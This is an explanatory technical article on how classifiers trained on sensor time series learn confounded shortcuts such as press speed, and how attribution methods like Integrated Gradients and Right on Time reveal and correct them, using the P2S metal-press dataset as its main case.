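# Finding unknown confounders in real sensor data

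## How a model learns the wrong part of a signal, and how explanations show it

Factories, hospitals and laboratories train machine-learning models on recordings from sensors attached to machines and people. A recording is usually a time series, a list of numbers measured at regular intervals, such as the force in a metal press or the voltage at a point on the scalp. In the most common task, classification, people label each recording (as "defective" or "normal", for example), and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. This procedure doesn't specify which part of the signal the model should use. If most of the defective parts in the data were made at high speed, the signs of high speed in the signal predict the label about as well as the signs of the defect do. A model that relies on the signs of speed will then do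 badly on defective parts made slowly.

The speed in this example is a confounder, a condition of the recording that correlates with the label in the collected data but may not when the model is used. The day of the measurement, the device, and the person who wore it can also be confounders. Some confounders are easy to guess in advance, but those that nobody thought to record are hard to find.

### Confounders, spurious correlations and shortcuts

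A spurious correlation is an association between a pattern in the signal and the label that comes from how people collected the data and not from the task. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such associations in text classifiers, starts from an inequality. An attribute value a and a label y form a candidate pair if

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

that is, if knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Suppose that half of 1,000 recordings are defective, and that 360 of the 400 made at high speed are. Knowing that the speed was high moves the probability of a defect from 0.5 to 0.9.

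The trouble is that a crack in the part satisfies the same inequality. Statistics on the data cannot separate the crack from the speed; someone has to say what the task is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from Darmstadt, builds this into its definition: a person declares some input features relevant to the task, and any correlation between the remaining features and the label counts as spurious. The survey's running example is a program that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Water in the background goes with waterbirds, and if the aim is to recognise the bird by its body, that correlation is spurious. If the aim were to recognise it by its habitat, the background would be the relevant part and the plumage the distraction. (The survey's use of the word is a little wider than the one above, since waterbirds really do sit on water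 more often, whoever takes the pictures.)

A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model relies on. *UNMASK* distinguishes shortcuts from spurious correlations in general. This distinction matters because a dataset may contain many spurious correlations, and the model may use only a few of them. A record of the speeds is enough to count how often speed and defect coincide, but finding out whether the model uses speed requires examining the model.

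To a statistician, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together although neither affects the other. Many machine learning researchers use the word loosely for any misleading feature, and the two senses can refer to opposite things. In the survey's causal reading of the bird example, the bird's body and abilities determine both where it lives and which label it gets, so the body is the confounder in the strict sense, even though it is what the model ought to use. In the loose sense, the confounder would be the water.

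The survey therefore recommends "shortcut" for the loose sense of "confounder", and at least one study has changed its wording in the same way. *Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) described recordings from a metal press as "naturally confounded", but its 2025 version describes the same recordings as containing "naturally occurring shortcuts". The press's speed is not a confounder in the strict sense, which requires a cause of both the forces in the curve and the quality of the parts, because it affects only the forces. The loose sense of "confounder" is still useful, because we need a term for the condition itself (the speed, the day), as distinct from the association it produces or a model's use of it.

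"Spurious correlation" also has an older meaning, which is a correlation between unrelated time series. About a century ago, the statistician Udny Yule asked why these correlations are so common. *Time Series Correlations and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hamzi, Clausel and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the answer. Simple shapes are common, and any two steady trends will correlate over a short enough period, as the distance from Neptune to the Sun once did with burglary rates. In the paper's simulations, false alarms were far more frequent between smooth series than between rough ones. A slow sensor drift is a smooth series, so it can correlate with anything else that rises steadily over an afternoon, even if the two have no common cause.

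### Why good test results do not rule out a shortcut

Training rewards a model only for correct outputs, so it does not discourage shortcuts that produce them. It can even favour shortcuts, because models tend to learn patterns that are easy to fit or have little noise, even when the defect itself is a noisy pattern. Large models can also memorise the few training examples that contradict a shortcut and keep using the shortcut for the rest.

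The standard check on a trained model is to measure its accuracy on data set aside before training. This catches memorising but not a shortcut, because the confounder correlates with the label in the set-aside data as it did in training. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, state that test samples from the same collection cannot diagnose the problem, since the shortcut inflates the score there too.

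How far the score can mislead is visible in an experiment by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. One of their tasks was to tell tissue with breast-cancer metastases from healthy tissue in microscope images from two hospitals, whose images differ in tint. They chose 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy ones came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from the other. They trained a network on 800 and validated it on the remaining 200, where it scored 99.0%. Then they tested it on 6,800 images with every combination of hospital and diagnosis in equal number, and the accuracy fell to 55.3%. A program that looked at nothing except the tint would have scored 98% and 50%. They repeated the exercise with other images:

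| Task | Confounder | Accuracy on validation data | Average accuracy over the four groups, test data | Accuracy in the worst group, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancerous or healthy tissue | Hospital | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
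| Early or growing ovarian follicle | Size of follicle | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

A "group" is one combination of label and confounder, such as healthy tissue from the second hospital. The experimenters chose the 98%, which is a severe setting. The follicle images are the exception because Delzer and Bender left those data as they found them. The damage there is milder, but still not reassuring. By their counts, sorting the 1,507 follicles by size alone would get about 82% right. The network got 84.5% on its ordinary test set, which is only slightly better.

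A model that learns a shortcut can appear to improve. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a test on recordings of emotional speech in which the experimenters added a cough to every utterance labelled "happy". They trained the model on four recording sessions and tested it on a fifth. The AUC, the probability that the model scores a random happy utterance higher than a random utterance with another label, rose from 0.761 without coughs to 0.943 with them. Testing on a separate session did not expose the shortcut, because that session contained the coughs too.

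New data help only if they include recordings where the confounder predicts the wrong label, and collecting such recordings deliberately requires knowing what the confounder is. Someone who does not know can instead test which parts of a recording the model's output depends on.

### Hiding a stretch and watching the output

An attribution is an explanation that scores each input value by its influence on the model's output. The simplest way to get one is perturbation. Suppose a model gives a ten-second recording a score of 0.92 for "defective". An analyst replaces the first tenth of a second with zeros, runs the model again and records the new score, then restores the original values and repeats the process for each remaining tenth. If the score stays near 0.92 except when the zeros fall between seconds four and five, where it drops to 0.30, the output depended on something in that second.

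The main advantage of this method is that it needs no access to the inside of the model. However, it misses a clue that appears twice in a recording, because hiding either copy leaves the other in place and the score does not change. Bolaños and colleagues use a version that hides several segments at a time. They cut each sound into 100-millisecond segments, overwrite various selections of them with zeros or noise, and record the model's output each time. They then fit a random forest (a simple model built from many decision trees) to predict the output from the list of hidden segments. The explanation is a plot over time of the weight the forest gives each segment.

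In every version, a recording with a gap in it may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

### Integrated Gradients

The other common method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes by a tiny amount. It takes little compute, because a neural network's gradients for all its inputs can be computed in a single pass. But the gradient alone can miss an input's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one input, x, where the output equals x from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

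Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, is to collect the gradient along the whole way from a neutral starting point to the actual input. The starting point is the baseline, x′. For input number i the score is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 (at the baseline) to 1 (at the input). In words: walk in a straight line from the baseline to the input, average the gradient over the walk, and multiply by how far the input value moved. In the example above the slope is 1 for the first half of the walk and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, as it should be.

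With two inputs, the credit is divided between two scores. Let the output be the smaller of two readings, F = min(x₁, x₂), with the input at (1, 3) and the baseline at (0, 0). The walk from the baseline to the input passes through the points (α, 3α), where x₁ is always the smaller reading. Raising x₁ a little therefore raises the output by the same amount, and raising x₂ a little does nothing. The average gradients are 1 and 0, so x₁ scores 1 × 1 = 1 and x₂ scores 3 × 0 = 0. The scores add up to 1, which equals the change in output from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it holds for any differentiable model.

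If we move the baseline to (1, 0) and keep the model and input the same, the first reading, x₁, no longer changes along the path, so it scores 0. The second reading, x₂, rises from 0 to 3, and the output rises with it until x₂ reaches 1, a third of the way along. The average gradient for x₂ is therefore 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives a score of 1, so all the credit has moved from x₁ to x₂.

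An attribution is always relative to a baseline, and the choice of baseline deserves more care than it usually gets. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. The equivalent for a sensor curve is less obvious. Engineers often rescale their curves to an average of zero before training, so a flat line at zero represents a steady average reading, which on many machines does not mean that signal is absent.

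In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points along the line, and checks completeness to see whether it used enough points. Among methods that accumulate gradients along a path, this one is provably the only one that always gives equal scores to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, rightly cautions that each proof of this kind fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Users also modify the formula. Kraus and colleagues, for example, multiply by the absolute distance |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| for their press curves. This changes the sign of the score wherever the curve lies below the baseline, so the scores may no longer add up.

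Even faithful scores show only which parts of the signal influence the model's output, not how the model combines their values. When a map of these scores looks strange, it can be hard to tell whether the problem is in the model or the explanation.

### Searching many explanations at once

One explanation concerns one recording. If the confounder shows in a fifth of the data, four explanations out of five may look perfectly sensible, and nobody inspects ten thousand of them. The best-known attempt to get around this is from 2019, when Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic and was in fact watching its questioners' faces.)

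Lapuschkin and colleagues first examined individual attributions using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which distributes a model's output backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to each unit's contribution, until every pixel has a share. In photographs of horses, a deep network's shares were concentrated on the horse and rider. An older type of classifier had similarly good test results, but its shares were concentrated in the lower left corner, where about one fifth of the horse pictures carried a line of text naming their source. To confirm that the classifier was using this tag, they cut it out of a horse picture, which considerably lowered the score for "horse". When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classification changed from "car" to "horse". The photographs had been public for years without anyone noticing the tag.

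Spectral Relevance Analysis was their way of doing such a search without relying on luck. It runs as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink all maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar each map is to every other, and treat the result as a network in which similar maps have strong links. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from this network (its Laplacian) give each map a short list of coordinates, in which tightly linked maps lie close together.
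4. Read off the number of groups from the eigenvalues, where a large jump between neighbouring values indicates well-separated clusters, and show a person those few clusters.

For horses, the analysis produced four clusters: horse with rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. The tag was already known. The more informative finding was about the deep network, which had behaved well on horses. In one of its clusters for "aeroplane", the scores were at the border of the image, on the padding that software adds to make pictures square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already checked the maps of all 20 classes by eye and missed the problem.

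Later tests gave less favorable results. Delzer and Bender applied the method to the datasets in the table above and to variants of them, and checked whether its clusters matched the known confounder. With the bright and dark backgrounds, they matched almost perfectly. With the watermark, the cluster for bold watermarks included 30 unsmiling faces, only six of which belonged there. For four of nine datasets, the clusters were too poor to use. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, and they doubt that someone who did not already know the confounder would have drawn the same ones. In fairness to the method, their rarest groups had ten images each, far fewer than a typical user would hope for.

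In the tissue images, the method ignored the tint and grouped several pictures by a black bar across part of the frame, which by chance appeared only in healthy samples. It grouped the portraits by background colour. These groupings were errors under the benchmark's rules, but they are useful to anyone looking for confounders that nobody planted.

*Cluster Paths* (2025) clusters the activity inside a network instead of its attributions. On photographs with a red patch on most cats and a blue patch on most dogs, the clusters split almost entirely by patch colour, though this is about as easy as a planted confounder gets. Bolaños and colleagues use other models to write descriptions of the influential sounds. Delzer and Bender also used counterfactual explanations, in which a program alters an image just enough to change the model's output. When the target output was a smile, the program sometimes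 left the mouth unchanged and made the watermark bolder.

### Why a curve is harder to read than a photograph

Most of these successes depend on the viewer recognising what the map highlights. Once the map highlighted the corner of the horse picture, anyone could see the text there. A map of a sensor curve may highlight samples 1,200 to 1,500, where the slope is slightly steeper. To recognise that slope as the effect of speed, a viewer has to know what the machine was doing at that moment. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) makes the general point that pixels and words tend to correspond to things people have names for, while neighbouring points in a time series need not.

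The confounder may also be present throughout the recording, like a steady hum from one device. Kechris and colleagues illustrated this case with a tiny network they built by hand. One filter lets slow oscillations through, another lets fast ones through, and the network uses them to separate waves of about 1 Hz from waves of about 4 Hz. Although the network's workings are fully known, Integrated Gradients over time produced evenly spaced highlights that did not reveal this rule. When the same method scored frequencies instead of moments, it marked 1 Hz for one class and 4 Hz for the other.

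There is a mathematical reason for the difference. If a recording has N samples, of which Nₜ are not zero, and its frequency spectrum has N_f components that are not zero, then Nₜ × N_f ≥ N. A pure tone has two such components, so in a recording of 1,000 samples it must occupy at least 500. An explanation over time spreads the tone's importance across all of them, so it hardly shows at any one. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) point out in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* that perturbation has the same problem, because blanking a few samples barely changes a long wave and so barely changes the output. They trained a network on artificial series that contained both a short distinctive shape and a dominant frequency. For the same network and the same series, the explanation over time marked the shape and the explanation over frequencies marked the frequency, so the explanation over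 time alone would not have shown that the frequency mattered.

Kraus and colleagues write that shortcuts in time series are "often less apparent" than in images. For their own recordings, they had an expert on the press mark by hand the parts of the curve that change with the press's speed.

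## A metal press: building a dataset whose confounder is known

To test whether a method finds confounders, researchers need recordings in which the confounder and where it appears are already known. They can add an artificial pattern to existing data or, with more work, record a real condition, such as speed, in every combination with the label. Kraus and colleagues did the latter with a metal press. They published the recordings as Production Press Sensor Data (P2S), which they describe as the first time-series dataset with explicitly marked shortcuts.

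The recordings came from a research project rather than a factory's quality control, so the experimenters could choose the speeds and ruin parts on purpose. In the project, SPP 2422's *Optimisation of the die face design of high-speed progressive dies*, machine-learning researchers and forming engineers at Darmstadt work on the surfaces of press tools.

### The tool, the sensor and the torn parts

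The tool is a progressive die, which shapes a part in several steps while the part stays attached to a strip of sheet metal. The strip is steel, 50 mm wide and 0.5 mm thick, and a feeder pushes it forward 60 mm between strokes. The first of four stations punches a 3 mm hole. Pins at the later stations fit into this hole to line up the strip. The second station cuts a round blank but leaves small arms that hold it to the strip. The third presses the blank into the die with a punch to give it depth, which is called deep drawing. The fourth cuts the part free. All four stations work at every stroke, each on a different part, so every stroke finishes one part.

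The P2S curves come from the deep-drawing station. A piezoelectric sensor, whose crystal produces an electric charge under pressure, sits in the plate above the punch and takes 25,000 readings a second. Each curve combines the force of the punch with that of the blank holder, a spring-loaded plate that presses the sheet onto the die while the punch draws the sheet in.

The sheet wrinkles if the blank holder grips it too weakly, and tears if the grip is too strong for it to slide into the die. Kraus and colleagues made defective parts by changing the hardness of the blank holder's springs, after which the parts burst and tore. They labeled whole runs rather than individual parts, so every stroke made with the altered springs counts as a defect.

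A switch starts each recording when the moving part of the press passes below a set height and stops it on the way back up. A full stroke takes 0.75 seconds at 80 strokes per minute and 0.27 seconds at 225, so a slow stroke yields about 2.8 times as many readings as a fast one. A model could have inferred the speed from the length of the recording alone. The experimenters first discarded curves whose length was far from the average of their run, then removed this clue by interpolating the rest to 4,096 points. Interpolation also puts each phase of the stroke at roughly the same position in every curve, so someone can mark a phase once and apply the mark to all of them.

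### One stroke on the force curve

Kraus and colleagues divide the curve at six points:

- **A:** The blank holder lands on the strip and presses it onto the die. From here to B its springs compress, and the force rises in a straight line.
- **B:** Deep drawing begins.
- **C:** The press reaches its lowest position and reverses, and the punch starts to move out of the material.
- **D:** The punch comes free. From here to E the springs relax, and the force falls in a straight line.
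- **E:** The blank holder lifts off, and the strip can move on to the next station.
- **F:** The recording stops.

The speed of the press affects this curve through friction and impact. Friction depends on how fast the sheet slides over the die. Drawing oil can reduce it, but the experimenters used none, so the effect of speed is particularly clear. Impact occurs when the blank holder hits the strip. If a higher stroke rate speeds up the press's motion without otherwise changing it, the blank holder lands 2.8 times as fast at 225 strokes per minute as at 80, with about eight times the kinetic energy.

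From this physics, the expert marked four regions of the curve:

| Points on the curve | Moment in the stroke | Effect of speed | Share of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800–950 | Blank holder lands | Impact | 3.7% |
| 1,380–1,600 | Deep drawing starts | Friction | 5.4% |
| 2,080–2,500 | Deep drawing ends | Friction | 10.3% |
| 3,250–3,550 | Blank holder lifts off | Impact | 7.3% |

Together these regions make up 1,090 of the 4,096 points, or about 27%. Each curve in the dataset comes with a mask, a list of 4,096 values that are 1 inside the regions and 0 elsewhere.

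### Crossing the speed with the defect

Crossing a confounder with a label means recording every value of one with every value of the other. For P2S, the experimenters ran the press at six rates, once with the normal springs and once with the altered ones at each rate:

| Strokes per minute | Normal springs | Altered springs |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Run 1: 193 curves | Run 7: 149 curves |
| 100 | Run 2: 193 curves | Run 8: 193 curves |
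| 150 | Run 3: 189 curves | Run 9: 188 curves |
| 175 | Run 4: 198 curves | Run 10: 196 curves |
| 200 | Run 5: 194 curves | Run 11: 193 curves |
| 225 | Run 6: 188 curves | Run 12: 190 curves |

In the full set of 2,264 curves, speed barely predicts the label. At every rate except 80, the numbers of normal and defective curves are within two of each other. Crossing speed with defect lets a researcher create a correlation between them by leaving runs out of the training data, then test the model on runs that contradict that correlation.

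Kraus and colleagues divide the runs in two ways. In the confounded split, the training data contain normal parts made slowly and defective parts made fast, and the test data contain the reverse. In the matched split, normal and defective parts both appear at every speed in the data. The last column below, calculated from the number of curves in each run, gives the accuracy of a rule that uses only the speed.

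| Split | Normal parts at | Defective parts at | Curves | Accuracy from speed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded, training | 80, 100, 150 | 175, 200, 225 | 1,154 | 100% |
| Confounded, test | 175, 200, 225 | 80, 100, 150 | 1,110 | 0% |
| Matched, training | 80, 150, 200 | 80, 150, 200 | 1,106 | 52% |
| Matched, test | 100, 175, 225 | 100, 175, 225 | 1,158 | 50% |

For the confounded split, a speed rule could be "defective if the press makes more than 160 strokes per minute". This rule classifies every training curve correctly and every test curve incorrectly. In the matched split, the speed rule with the highest training accuracy labels every curve normal, because normal curves slightly outnumber defective ones at each of the three speeds.

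In many tests for shortcuts, researchers remove the misleading pattern, so a model that relied on it has to guess. The confounded test is harsher because the pattern is still present and points to the wrong answer. This also makes a score near 50% hard to interpret, since the model may be guessing, or it may be using the speed for some parts and the defect for others.

The P2S training data also contain no curves that contradict the confounder, whereas 2% of the training images did in Delzer and Bender's experiments. A model that relies entirely on speed therefore makes no training errors from which it could learn to use anything else. Speed is probably also the easier pattern to learn. On the dataset's public page, *Production Press Sensor Data (P2S)*, Kraus and colleagues note that speed changes the curves a lot, while the difference between normal and defective runs is subtler.

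They use the matched split as a reference for how well the same kind of model does without the shortcut. The reference is reasonable but not exact, because the two test sets have only three runs in common, so the two accuracies are based on partly different parts. The matched split is also less demanding. Its training data include normal parts at up to 200 strokes per minute, while in the confounded split a model must judge normal parts at 175 to 225 after training on none above 150. Even a model that looked only for the defect might find this harder, because the signs of the defect may look different at high speed. Some of the gap between the two accuracies could therefore come from unfamiliar combinations of speed and part condition, and not from reliance on speed.

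Kraus and colleagues gave the same 12 runs, regions and splits in the first version of the paper, in early 2024, as in 2025, and the dataset's page lists the same runs and splits. Other groups do not seem to have used the dataset. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025), a later work on the same problem, went back to a planted pattern in its case study, which used a spike at the start of motion readings from a robot dog.

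### Seventeen minutes of pressing

P2S contains 2,264 curves but only 12 observations of any influence that varies from run to run. At these stroke rates, each run covers between 50 seconds and two and a half minutes of pressing, and all 12 runs together cover just under 17 minutes (a little more with the discarded strokes). Within a run, each part follows the previous one by less than a second, so the temperature of the tool and the condition of the sensor hardly change.

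The dataset also has only one run for each combination of speed and state. If the normal and defective curves at 150 strokes per minute differ, the cause may be the springs or something else that happened to differ between run 3 and run 9. A second normal run at 150 would have shown how much the curves vary between runs with the same speed and state.

A difference peculiar to one run does limited harm, because both splits are group-wise. They keep each run entirely in training or entirely in test, so a model that memorised a quirk of run 3 would gain nothing from it in the test. A condition shared by all six defective runs would be more serious. The experimenters numbered the normal runs 1 to 6 and the defective ones 7 to 12. If they also recorded them in this order, which would be sensible because they would have to change the springs only once, then anything else that changed between the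 two sets would correlate with the label at every speed. The tool may have been warmer by then, or its parts may have sat slightly differently after someone opened it to reach the springs. No selection from these 12 runs could remove such a correlation. The matched split would contain it too, and a second confounder would then explain part of its high accuracy. Alternating the springs between runs would have guarded against this, but it would have required opening the tool many more times.

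This objection is speculative for P2S, but other industrial data show signs of the problem. *FactoryNet* (2026) tests fault detection on two robot arms, using test recordings from sessions that contained both normal and faulty operation. Adding all the other recordings of the same robot to the training data changed the best score by between −0.10 and +0.04, although it should have helped. Adding the second robot's recordings lowered the score by up to a further 0.1. The likely explanation is that the model learned to recognise the session or the robot's program, because most of the added recordings (77% for one arm, 68% for the other) came from sessions with only one class, as do all the recordings in P2S.

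### How natural is the shortcut?

Kraus and colleagues' phrase "naturally occurring" fits the marks that speed leaves on the curve, which nobody added by hand. But the correlation between speed and defect in P2S exists only because the experimenters put certain runs in the training data and left out the others.

The defect is artificial too, and the hardness of the springs used to simulate it is itself a confounder, perfectly correlated with the label in both splits. The force of a spring is proportional to its compression, so changing the springs should alter the slope of the curve between A and B, where they compress, and between D and E, where they relax. Judging by the positions of the marked regions, these stretches lie outside the mask, at about 950 to 1,380 and 2,500 to 3,250. A model that ignores the mask's regions can therefore still do well by using these slopes, but it would be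 detecting the springs rather than the tear. In a factory, a part may tear because of a flaw in the strip or a worn punch, even when the springs are fine, and such a model could miss it.

The premise that speed does not affect the quality of the parts fits these runs, where the press made good parts at all six rates with the normal springs, but it may not hold elsewhere. According to PtU's *OEE Maximization*, a summary of another project at the Darmstadt forming institute, companies usually run progressive dies at 20 to 100 strokes per minute, although high-speed presses can reach 2,000. They stay far below the limit partly to protect the tool and the quality of the parts. Most of the rates in P2S are above that usual range. In a plant where running fast does spoil parts, speed would also be a confounder in the strict sense, and a model that took it into account would be at most partly wrong.

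### What the expert marked

The four regions come from prior knowledge. The experimenters knew that speed was the confounder because they had set it themselves, and the expert worked out from the mechanics where its effects should appear. This is a good way to obtain an answer key, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found the confounder from the recordings, and the key is only as complete as the expert's analysis of the mechanics.

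Kraus and colleagues write on the dataset's page that the mask covers only the intervals that speed affects most, and that separating speed's influence completely is "difficult, if not impossible". Vibration may be one reason. In *Identifying productivity-limiting factors in progressive die stamping*, Molitor, Kokozinski and colleagues (2025) used sensors and machine learning to find disturbances that depend on the stroke rate, then reduced both vibration and friction in a progressive die. (Kokozinski also helped make P2S.) Vibration could also affect the curve outside the four masked intervals. If the tool vibrates at a fixed frequency throughout the stroke, interpolating to 4,096 points puts 2.8 times as many oscillations into a slow curve as into a fast one. A model could then infer the speed from the spacing of the oscillations almost anywhere on the curve.

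The opposite error is also possible, because the marked regions may contain signs of the defect. Friction depends on pressure as well as speed. In *Frictional Characteristics of Deep-Drawing Quality Steel Sheets*, Szewczyk, Szwajka and Trzepieciński (2022) varied pressure and lubrication when they tested the grade of steel used in P2S. The blank holder's springs set the pressure on the sheet, so changing them should change the friction at the start and end of deep drawing, the two regions the expert marked because friction there varies with speed. The tearing also happens during deep drawing.

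Both errors matter when someone uses the mask to grade an explanation. An attribution outside the four regions counts as correct even if the model uses the speed there, and one inside them counts as a mistake even if the model detects the torn metal. The crossed design allows a partial check of the mask. Subtracting the average normal curve at 80 strokes per minute from the one at 225 gives the effect of speed at each of the 4,096 points, and subtracting normal from defective curves at the same rate gives the effect of the springs. Where both differences are large, a binary mask cannot assign the point to speed or the springs alone.

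## A metal press: finding the confounded regions in rounds

Kraus and colleagues recorded the press to test Right on Time (RioT), a training method that uses a mask like the expert's to steer a model away from the marked parts of a curve. They presented RioT at ECML PKDD 2025, a European machine-learning conference, as a way to correct a model once somebody has marked its shortcut. When they explained the corrected model on the press data, they found that it relied on wrong regions they had not yet masked. If this happens generally, repeatedly explaining and correcting a model could reveal confounded regions that nobody had listed.

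### A penalty on attributions

RioT has four steps, which Kraus and colleagues call Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise:

1. Select the recordings to work on, which by default means all of them.
2. Explain the model's output for each recording with Integrated Gradients, starting from a baseline of zero.
3. Obtain feedback in the form of a mask over the points the model should not use. A mask of zeros means that nobody has objected to anything.
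4. Revise the model by training it with a loss that grows with the attributions inside the mask.

The user can then go back to step 2 with the revised model. The loss in step 4 is

L = L_RA + λ · L_RR, where L_RR = (1/D) Σₓ Σₜ (eₜ(x) · aₜ(x))².

The first term, L_RA (for "right answer"), is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the outputs get closer to the labels. In the second term, L_RR (for "right reason"), D is the number of training curves, eₜ(x) is the attribution at point t of curve x, and aₜ(x) is the value of the mask at that point (1 or 0). Multiplying by the mask removes the attributions outside it, so only the squares of those inside add to the loss. λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training.

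If a curve has five points with attributions 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, and a mask covers the second and third, the penalty is 0.6² + 0.2² = 0.40. If training shifts the model's reliance to the first point, so that the attributions become 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.02. The absolute distance in Kraus and colleagues' version of Integrated Gradients doesn't affect these results, because squaring removes the sign. Attributions outside the mask don't add to the penalty, so a model can lower it by switching to another shortcut that nobody has marked. It therefore makes sense to explain the model a second time.

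The penalty slows training because an attribution already contains a gradient, and the program has to differentiate the attribution again with respect to the model's weights. A standard trick keeps the extra computation manageable by avoiding the full matrix of second derivatives.

Kraus and colleagues chose λ on validation data. This works well for the public series to which they added patterns, because they left the validation data free of the pattern. It is harder for the press data, because the confounded split assigns all 12 runs to either training or test, so any validation curves must come from one or the other. Speed still predicts the label perfectly in the training runs, so a good score on their curves is no reason to prefer a larger λ. Curves from the test runs would give a better λ, but the test would no longer be independent. Delzer and Bender had the same problem with their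 images, where it made tuning correction methods unreliable.

### Two rounds on the press

For the press, Kraus and colleagues used a small convolutional network, which slides learned filters along the curve. They first trained it on the confounded split without a penalty. Its attributions concentrated in the two middle regions of the expert's mask, where deep drawing starts and ends and where speed acts through friction. They masked these 640 points and trained again. The new attributions lay partly in other wrong regions, so they extended the mask to the places where the blank holder lands and lifts off, for a total of 1,090 points. After that, the model relied on the rest of the curve.

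| Training data | Masked regions | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded split | None | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.14 |
| Confounded split | Two (friction) | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.78 ± 0.05 |
| Confounded split | Four (friction and impact) | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
| Matched split | None | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |

These are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on normal and defective parts. The ± is the standard deviation over five training runs.

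The test accuracy of 0.66 is low, but a model that used only the speed would have done far worse. Because the test reverses the labels, any speed rule's training and test accuracies add up to about 1, while the network's add up to 1.65. The network must also have used something else that separates the normal runs from the altered ones, and for about two thirds of the test parts this evidence outweighed the speed.

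Perhaps speed determined the model's predictions only at the extremes. A model that misjudged the slowest defective run and the fastest normal run, and got the other four right, would score about 0.70. Separate accuracies for the six test runs would show whether this happened, but the published table averages them. The spread of 0.14 suggests that the mixture also varied considerably from one training to the next on the same data.

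Assuming the five trainings per row are independent, the improvement of 0.16, from 0.66 to 0.82, has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is probably real. The step from 0.78 to 0.82 is much less certain, because its standard error is about 0.035, nearly as large as the step. But only this second step bears on finding hidden confounders, because the first, from 0.66 to 0.78, only shows that a penalty helps once somebody knows where to put it.

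It is also unclear whether the first model already used the landing and lift-off of the blank holder, or started to use them only when the penalty discouraged it from using the friction regions. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) lists the second possibility as a limitation of such corrections, citing earlier work on images which found that suppressing some shortcuts can make a model rely more on others. If the press model behaved this way, only a second round could have revealed the outer regions, however carefully the first explanation was examined.

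### The missing 0.13

Masking all four regions closes a little over half of the gap between 0.66 and 0.95. Some of the remaining 0.13 may be unrelated to shortcuts, since the model trained on matched speeds is evaluated on a partly different and probably easier test. The rest could come from speed information outside the mask, from the mask covering evidence of the defect, or from a penalty that is only partly effective.

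The curve may also contain speed information outside the mask, because vibration could affect all of it. That information could also depend on the relation between two points, such as the relative heights of two peaks. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a single score per time step cannot express how a value at one moment changes the effect of a value at another. An expert who looks at two highlighted stretches separately may find each reasonable and never consider that the model compares them.

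A penalty on the two friction regions may discourage the model from using evidence of tearing as well as of speed. Ghitu and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate masks by deliberately altering the masks of two image datasets. They moved some masks far from the shortcut, shifted others slightly, shrank some and enlarged others. Enlarging did the most harm because it suppressed features that the model needed, while shrinking had little effect on their method. On the press, extending the mask from two regions to four did not lower the accuracy, so the outer regions probably hold little evidence that the model needed, though the middle ones might.

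The penalty squares each attribution, so a model can lower it by spreading its reliance over many points. An attribution of 0.6 on one point adds 0.36 to the penalty, while the same total spread evenly over the 420 points at the end of deep drawing adds less than 0.001. Neighbouring points on a force curve have nearly the same value, so a network can easily average over them. Attributions, and therefore the penalty, are also small wherever the curve passes close to the zero baseline, even if slow and fast curves differ clearly there.

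The penalty is also limited because Integrated Gradients only follows a straight line from zero to the curve, scaling every point by the same factor. *TIMING* (2025) points out that this preserves the relations between moments, so the method cannot show how the model responds when those relations change. It never tests a curve in which only the marked region changes, although that would be the direct way to check whether the model still uses the region.

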